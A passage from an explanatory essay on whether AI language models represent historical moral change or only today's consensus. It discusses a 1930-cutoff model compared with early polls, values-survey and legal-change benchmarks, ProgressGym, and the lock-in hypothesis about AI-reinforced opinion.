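The count also depends on how the researchers questioned GPT-5.5. In 94 of its first 300 answers, it commented on the question instead of taking a position, so they restricted its answers to two possible positions. Someone who asked the same questions in an ordinary chat might often get no verdict to compare with Talkie's.

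### How well do Talkie's answers match early polls?

After choosing the answers, the researchers compared Talkie's side on each of the eight Gallup questions with the majority in the oldest available poll on that question. The two matched on five of the eight, or five of seven excluding abortion, because the 1962 poll asked about a specific case and the new sentence is general.

This is weak support, because tossing a coin for each question would match at least five of eight polls about 36% of the time. With so few questions, even a model that represented 1930 quite well could have got this result by bad luck.

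The polls are also too late. Some date from the 1960s, more than thirty years after Talkie's text ends. A mismatch between Talkie and the polls could mean that Talkie misrepresents 1930, that opinion changed before pollsters asked about it, or that published writers and the public disagreed. The researchers treat agreement as evidence about the model's voice, not as a test of whether the model matches the opinion of its era.

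*Time Machine Experiments* attributes the questions to the Gallup World Poll, but Gallup began that international survey in the 2000s. Questions from the 1930s more likely come from Gallup's early American polls. Anyone reusing the figures should find the original question, its date and who answered it.

Even a correctly labelled poll is an imperfect record of what people of the era thought right and wrong. Gallup designed its early samples to resemble voters, so they included too few women and very few Black Southerners, whom Southern states largely kept from voting. Polls still have a major advantage over published writing because they include people who never published anything.

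### What people learned from talking to Talkie

The researchers also tested whether Talkie would change how people see the past. Many people believe that morals have declined, although repeated surveys suggest that how people rate the morality around them has stayed fairly stable for decades. Of the participants, who came from Britain and the United States, 121 talked to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. After a short conversation, they predicted how their model would complete four of the twelve sentences and what reasons it would give.

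Before and after, participants rated how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. They did this for people today and for people about 100 years ago. The measure of perceived decline was

*D* = rating of people today − rating of people 100 years ago

so a negative number means that people seem to have become worse.

| | *D* before | *D* after | Rating of people 100 years ago, before | Rating of people 100 years ago, after |
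|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to Talkie | −0.80 | 0.07 | 5.49 | 4.66 |
| Talked to GPT-5.5 | −0.61 | −0.54 | 5.54 | 5.39 |

Talkie's group stopped seeing a decline because their opinion of the past fell, while their ratings of people today hardly changed. They were also more likely than the other group to say the conversation had changed how they saw past and present, but no more likely to say it had made them reconsider their own values.

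The trial can't show that the cutoff date caused the effect, because participants knew their model was meant to represent 1930 and the two models also differ in size, style and ability. The modern Talkie would be a better comparison. The researchers took the second measurement within minutes, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

It is also unclear whether the new ratings are more accurate. The twelve subjects include race, sex and punishment, where 1930 is likely to look worst to a modern participant, and participants who talked freely with Talkie often asked about the rights of women and minorities. They then gave lower ratings for how much people of that time valued kindness and honesty in general. But someone in 1930 could have valued kindness highly and still opposed interracial marriage without seeing any conflict. Participants who inferred from such views that people valued kindness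 less may have been judging them by a present-day idea of what kindness requires.

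## Do a model's answers show that it represents moral change, or only today's consensus?

A model that condemns slaveholding in 1790 could have learned any of three things about slavery:

- Consensus only: people today condemn it. The model gives that answer for every date.
- Stock phrases: people today condemn it, and answers about the past usually include a remark such as "it was accepted then". The model adds the remark when a date looks old enough.
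- Moral change: opinion shifted at particular times and places, among particular groups, and through particular arguments. The model can use this to answer questions that its training text doesn't answer directly.

The same model can fit different hypotheses on different subjects. It might represent the change in opinion on American slavery in detail, because thousands of books describe that change, but have only a stock phrase for medieval moneylending.

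A model's verdicts won't show whether it represents moral change or only today's consensus. Quiggin thinks slavery was always wrong and knows a good deal about its history, so he would presumably condemn a slaveholder of 1690, 1790 or 1890. A model that represents only today's consensus would do the same. A verdict by the era's standard is no better evidence. A model may excuse a Virginia planter because it represents how planters and Quakers argued in 1790, or because it has a stereotype of the past as uniformly cruel.

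Comparing a model's verdicts with its reports of each era's norms is more informative when done at many dates. If the verdict stays the same while the reports follow the historical evidence, the model represents the change and judges every period by one standard. If neither changes, the model may represent only today's consensus. If the reports switch from "accepted" to "condemned" at about the same date for every country and practice, the model is probably using a stock phrase.

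### Tests with different predictions

A date-swap test compares two periods, while a longer series of dates and places can show whether a model's reports of an era's views change when actual opinion did. Slavery is a good subject because its history is uneven. France abolished it in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. Brazil kept it until 1888. A model that has learned only that people gradually turned against slavery will miss the French reversal and probably put the change in Brazil too early.

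| Test | Consensus only | Stock phrases | Moral change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One practice at many dates and places | The same report everywhere | One switch, at about the same date everywhere | Shifts near the known turning points, which differ by place |
| Reversals | None | None, since opinion only ever moves towards today's | Reports move back where opinion did |
| Little-known practices | Today's view of the practice | "Accepted at the time", even if people condemned it | The right direction, or a statement that the model lacks the information |
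| Dissenters | Can't tell a critic of 1688 from one of today | Critics appear shortly before the reform | Critics appear at the right date, with the right arguments |
| Practices people may condemn later | None, or whatever critics already attack | The same list, plus "future generations may judge us" | Reasons that also explain past changes |

A model can easily memorise famous turning points, such as the dates of abolition, because encyclopedias list them, but an indirect question is harder to answer from memory. For example, a researcher could ask how likely an English grocer's customers were to refuse West Indian sugar on moral grounds in 1751 and in 1792. The question doesn't mention slavery, but the two answers should differ greatly because abolitionists began a sugar boycott in 1791.

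Forestalling, or buying up goods on their way to market, would work as a little-known test case. Parliament repealed the old statutes against it in 1772, and four years later Adam Smith compared the popular fear of forestallers to the fear of witches. But in 1800, when bread was expensive, a London jury convicted a corn dealer of a closely related offence. A good report of the era's standards in 1800 would therefore separate economists' views from those of the wider public.

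To test whether a model accounts for early dissenters, researchers could give it an undated argument against slavery, such as the Quakers' 1688 appeal to treat others as one would want to be treated, and ask for the earliest date someone might have made it. They would have to put the argument in modern English, since old spelling would reveal the date.

Predictions about the future are the weakest of these tests. Many writers already expect later generations to condemn factory farming, so a model could name it under any of the three hypotheses, and nobody can check the answer yet. Predictions from period-bounded models can be checked. *Time Machine Experiments* mentions that developers built such models partly to see whether they could anticipate ideas and social changes from after their cutoff. Someone could ask Talkie, whose text ends in 1930, which practices of its day people would later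 condemn, and compare the answers with what happened. The results would be hard to interpret, because Talkie might get an answer wrong only through weak reasoning, or get it right because later text leaked into its training.

### Two decades of measured change

The closest existing test covers recent values in general rather than historical wrongs. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four models with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values. The comparison covered 40 countries, each surveyed three or four times between about 1999 and 2023.

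The ten survey items covered subjects such as national pride, obedience in children and whether contested conduct is justifiable. For each country and survey year, the researchers produced numerical era reports by asking a model what share of people would choose each answer and averaging ten repetitions. They then plotted the real and estimated answers on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

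Between one survey and the next, a country takes a step across this map. If *a* is the model's step and *b* the real one, the cosine of the angle between them measures whether they point the same way:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The agreement score is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For the whole change from first survey to last, the median score was between 0.71 and 0.89. But most countries moved towards secular and self-expression values in these years, so a model could score well using only the rule that people used to be more traditional, as the stock-phrase hypothesis suggests.

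Daryani and colleagues therefore shuffled each model's steps among the periods and measured the agreement again:

timing signal = average cosine in the right order − average cosine after shuffling

Shuffling keeps the general trend but removes the dates. A signal near zero means the model's estimates contain no information about when a country changed.

| Model | Lag behind latest survey | Share of real change reproduced | Timing signal | Reversals reproduced, out of 6 |
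|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 0.45 | 0.085 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 0.58 | 0.049 (not significant) | 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 0.56 | 0.123 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 0.68 | 0.003 (not significant) | 0 |

The researchers measured the lag with questions that named a country but no year. For each answer, they found the survey it resembled most and counted the years from that survey to the latest one. So even a model that represents only "today's" consensus may represent one that is several years old, which fits with pretraining text that spans a decade or more.

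The third column gives the median for the ten countries where opinion moved clearly in one direction. Qwen reproduced the most change but had no timing signal, so a model whose answers vary a lot with the date doesn't necessarily represent when opinion shifted. The models also slightly overstated the change in the four most stable countries, as applying a general rule about progress would.

Six countries changed direction sharply during the period: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. A reversal counted as reproduced if the model's answers changed direction sharply at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance. Only 4 of the 24 country-model combinations met both conditions. Claude's answers for Zimbabwe reversed direction almost completely at the right survey but covered only 19% of the real distance.

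Gemini did better than a stock phrase would. Its timing signal persisted in every version of the analysis, and Claude and GPT also had clear signals among the 14 countries with four surveys. The models therefore seem to represent some moral change, though much less than the surveys recorded.

It's unclear how far this applies to older history. Historians have written many books explaining the abolition of slavery, but few people have written about how Kyrgyz values changed between 2003 and 2020, so models may do better on slavery. Daryani and colleagues point out that a model may store information their questions didn't bring out. They found that naming the latest survey's year made answers no more accurate than naming no year, but both versions of that question are about roughly the present.

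### Models built to represent change

Researchers can also use a method that separates text by date. In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie and three colleagues at the University of Toronto used a separate set of word embeddings for each decade from 1800 to 2000, based on the text of Google Books. Word embeddings give each word a list of numbers, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists.

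They started from words with a known moral meaning, sorted into ten categories such as care, harm, fairness and cheating. To classify a new word, they measured its distance from the average of each category:

*p*(*c* | *q*) ∝ exp(−‖*q* − *m*_c‖)

Here *q* is the word's list of numbers and *m*_c is the average for category *c*. The category whose average is nearest to *q* gets the highest probability. The method was tested on words with known categories, using embeddings from the 1990s. It distinguished virtue from vice correctly 90% of the time and picked the right one of the ten categories 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

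The word "slavery" was on the border between virtue and vice at the start of the nineteenth century and moved steadily towards vice, with a drop around the 1860s. "Democracy" was close to words for subversion in 1800 and later moved towards fairness.

These curves track which words appear near a given word, and that only partly reflects moral opinion. The drop for "slavery" coincides with the American Civil War, when writers mentioned slavery in connection with death and rebellion whatever they thought of it. British opinion had turned against slavery decades earlier. Words also change meaning, as "gay" did in the twentieth century. The method still gives useful rough scores for each era, but it depends entirely on the researchers having sorted the text by decade. A language model learns from all periods together and has to infer which views belong to which date.

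Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, applied the same idea to language models. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained Llama 3, a modern model, further on each century separately. With two sizes for each of nine centuries, this produced 18 historical models. They used these as stand-ins for the people of each century and summarised each one's values in 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions. They then set an AI system three tasks:

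- Follow: the system receives one century's preferences at a time and has to match that century's values. A perfect score is 8.
- Predict: it receives the same information but scores higher for resembling later centuries. A perfect score is 45.
- Coevolve: the stand-in for people also learns from the system's answers, so a backward-looking system can hold people back. The score, again out of 45, depends on how closely the people's values come to resemble those of later centuries.

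All three scores add up cosines between lists of values. The team tried two basic approaches. "Lifelong" training simply retrains the system on each new century's preferences. "Extrapolative" training first projects the preferences forward, in the simplest case along a straight line:

next century = 2 × this century − last century

Suppose people preferred answer B to answer A in the eighteenth century (scored −1) and A to B in the nineteenth (+1). The projection for the twentieth is 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3, a stronger preference for A, so the training data includes that comparison three times. A more elaborate version fits a curve to preferences from three centuries and projects two centuries ahead.

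Lifelong training had the best scores for Follow (7.03) and Predict (31.7). Projection did better only for Coevolve, where the curve scored 39.0 and lifelong training 38.6. The straight line never had the best score. The results also depended on which standard method of preference training the team used, and the team calls its findings exploratory.

A score of 7.03 out of 8 is less impressive than it sounds because a system that never changed might also have scored well. The models of all nine centuries gave similar answers to questions about basic moral concerns, and the main results don't include an unchanging system for comparison. The historical models probably resemble each other partly because all of them started as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. A modern model also cleaned up the old documents and translated them into modern English. The paper states that its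 historical models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. Talkie and other period-bounded models avoid the problem of starting from a model trained on modern text.

A more basic difficulty with the Predict task is that its score rewards a system for resembling later centuries, whatever people believed then, although the team describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress. A nineteenth-century system that anticipated the later enthusiasm for eugenics would earn credit for it. Projection can also only strengthen or weaken preferences between the listed answers. People writing moral questions in 1300 would hardly have asked about votes for women, and extrapolating from their answers would not have produced the idea. The paper acknowledges this too, and suggests that new concepts have been a main force in moral progress.

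### Law as a case with checkable answers

Courts often have to apply a rule that has since changed, and statutes and rulings have exact dates. South Korea's Constitutional Court, for example, upheld the crime of adultery in 2008 and struck it down in 2015. A model's answer about an adultery case from 2005 can therefore be checked against the law that applied to it, unlike its verdict on a medieval moneylender.

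*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) is a test built from Korean cases of this kind. In 100 of the questions, the model reads a summary of a judgment and a description of how the law later changed. It then sees four combinations of when the act and the trial took place, and must choose the only one that would lead to the same outcome, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Correct when the earlier rule applies | Correct when the later rule applies |
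|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 49.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 20.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 62.0% |

A model that scored far below chance was choosing wrong answers systematically, most likely by applying the newer rule to older cases. The question described the change, so the models didn't have to remember anything. More reasoning removed much of the bias, so a quick answer about a historical person may be more anachronistic than a considered one from the same model. Stronger models have come out since and may well do better.

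Some of the difficulty is purely legal. If the act came before a constitutional ruling and the trial came after it, the court may have to dismiss the case, which matches neither the old verdict nor the new one.

Another 100 questions ask why the courts' judgments changed. The options are a change in society's norms, a new legal text, a new interpretation by the courts, or new facts such as a change in technology. With low reasoning effort, Gemini answered 70.7% correctly and GPT-5 54.7%. Gemini was too quick to choose society's norms, and GPT-5 to choose new facts. Researchers could ask the same kind of question about moral change. A model that explains every reform by saying that attitudes evolved is using a stock phrase to explain the causes of change as well as to date it.

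Jung and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, LawShift (Han and colleagues, 2025), which found that models often fail to adjust their judgments properly after a statute changes. Such tests are still rare. *NitiBench+* (2026) reviewed 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that 44 cite statutes in their reference answers. Nine record which version of the statute applies, and none grades a model on it. Yet most of the Thai court decisions in the same study cite law that has since changed.

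The analogy between law and morality is limited, though. A legislature can change the law on a given day, while moral opinion usually shifts over decades and at different speeds in different groups. Jung and colleagues deliberately left out gradual and ambiguous changes. Legal dates are also poor evidence of moral turning points. For example, Britain stopped hanging murderers in the 1960s, although most of the public still supported hanging.

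Legal rules also determine which version of a law applies to whom. After the Korean ruling, people convicted of adultery since the court had last upheld the law in 2008 could ask for a retrial, but people convicted earlier could not. That cutoff does not mean the morality of adultery changed in 2008. Similarly, a judge can correctly apply a Virginia statute of 1790 without approving of slavery. But someone who thinks an era's moral norms settle whether an act was wrong, as a statute settles whether it was legal, has accepted Temporal Moral Relativism.

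### Does averaging present judgments freeze them?

If a model holds only today's consensus, its users may come to treat that consensus as final. Talat and colleagues make this objection to Delphi and its crowdsourced judgments. Averaging can work for a question like the weight of an ox, which anyone can check. In a guessing contest that the statistician Francis Galton reported on in 1907, the average guess was very close to the ox's weight. Talat and colleagues consider it a category error to treat morality the same way, because the average moral judgment usually reflects the majority or the status quo, and the majority can be wrong. Their example is hostility to Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe.

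Talat's team also argue that moral views improve through disagreement. Abolitionists and gay rights campaigners began as minorities and had to contest what most people thought. Nobody can argue with an average in this way, and the team call a system built on one "populism without democracy".

This is a strong argument against treating a model's verdict as correct just because most people agree with it. To freeze opinion, a model would also have to stop people from changing their minds. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to *ProgressGym*, describes how this could happen. A model learns opinions from its users and repeats them. The users take the repetition as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the model then learns that confidence too.

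They represent this mathematically with *N* − 1 users and one model, all trying to estimate some unknown quantity. Let *λ*₁ be the weight the model gives to each user's opinion and *λ*₂ the weight each user gives to the model's. The group becomes confident in a false answer if

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The proof assumes that there is a true value and that users never correct for hearing their own opinions repeated back to them. It applies to moral beliefs only if they behave like estimates of a fact, which many philosophers deny.

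Qiu and He's team also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions on a controversial topic and consulted an "authority" that summarised those opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions ended up near one extreme. But the copies received no new evidence and had no other source to consult.

The data from real users are mixed. The team analysed 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. Over a year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three model updates. Among the heaviest users, all six analyses pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Less variety also doesn't mean more agreement, since people can disagree about the same few subjects.

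*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) later tested a possible remedy by training models to give less weight to reports that merely repeat earlier ones. In simulated feedback loops, this reduced the drift in the models' beliefs and two measures of error by 65% to 91% on average. A model trained this way might be less likely to mistake a popular view for a well-supported one.

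Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) reply differently to the worry about averages. In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, they argue that a model trained on a very large share of human writing has already absorbed many conflicting moral systems and the history of how people came to hold them. On their view, alignment training then "chisels away" most of these systems and leaves the values of whoever did the training. If they are right, a model's default verdict on the past would reflect much less than the model has learned about morality.

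Their argument is theoretical, and the paper includes no experiment. They admit that training text may be unrepresentative and that it leaves out cultures with mainly oral traditions. Another problem is that text from many periods helps only if the model keeps the periods separate. A model that averaged the opinions of 1790 and 2020 would produce a view of slavery that hardly anyone has ever held. Talat's team object to the same kind of averaging across a smaller group of people.

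Some indirect evidence supports Pock's side. In the Chronologic test, GPT-6 Astra wrote convincingly as a person of 1861 despite its chat training, so developers can evidently narrow a model's default voice without erasing what it has learned about other periods. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which a simple classifier could identify moral categories such as harm and fairness from a model's internal activity, although such representations can be brittle. That research covered types of moral concern, not historical periods. A researcher could train a similar classifier to identify a period's opinion of a practice from the model's activity, then test it on practices and periods left out of the training. If the classifier succeeded where the model's own descriptions of a period's opinion failed, the model would hold information that its answers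 don't show.

A simpler experiment would give the same dated questions to a model before and after its post-training. If the earlier version placed turning points and dissenters more accurately, post-training would have damaged the model's account of moral change or made it harder to elicit. If both versions described each era's views equally well and differed only in their verdicts, post-training would have changed the standard the model applies by default but not its account of the past. Base models are poor at following instructions, so the questions would have to be sentences to complete, as in *Time Machine Experiments*.
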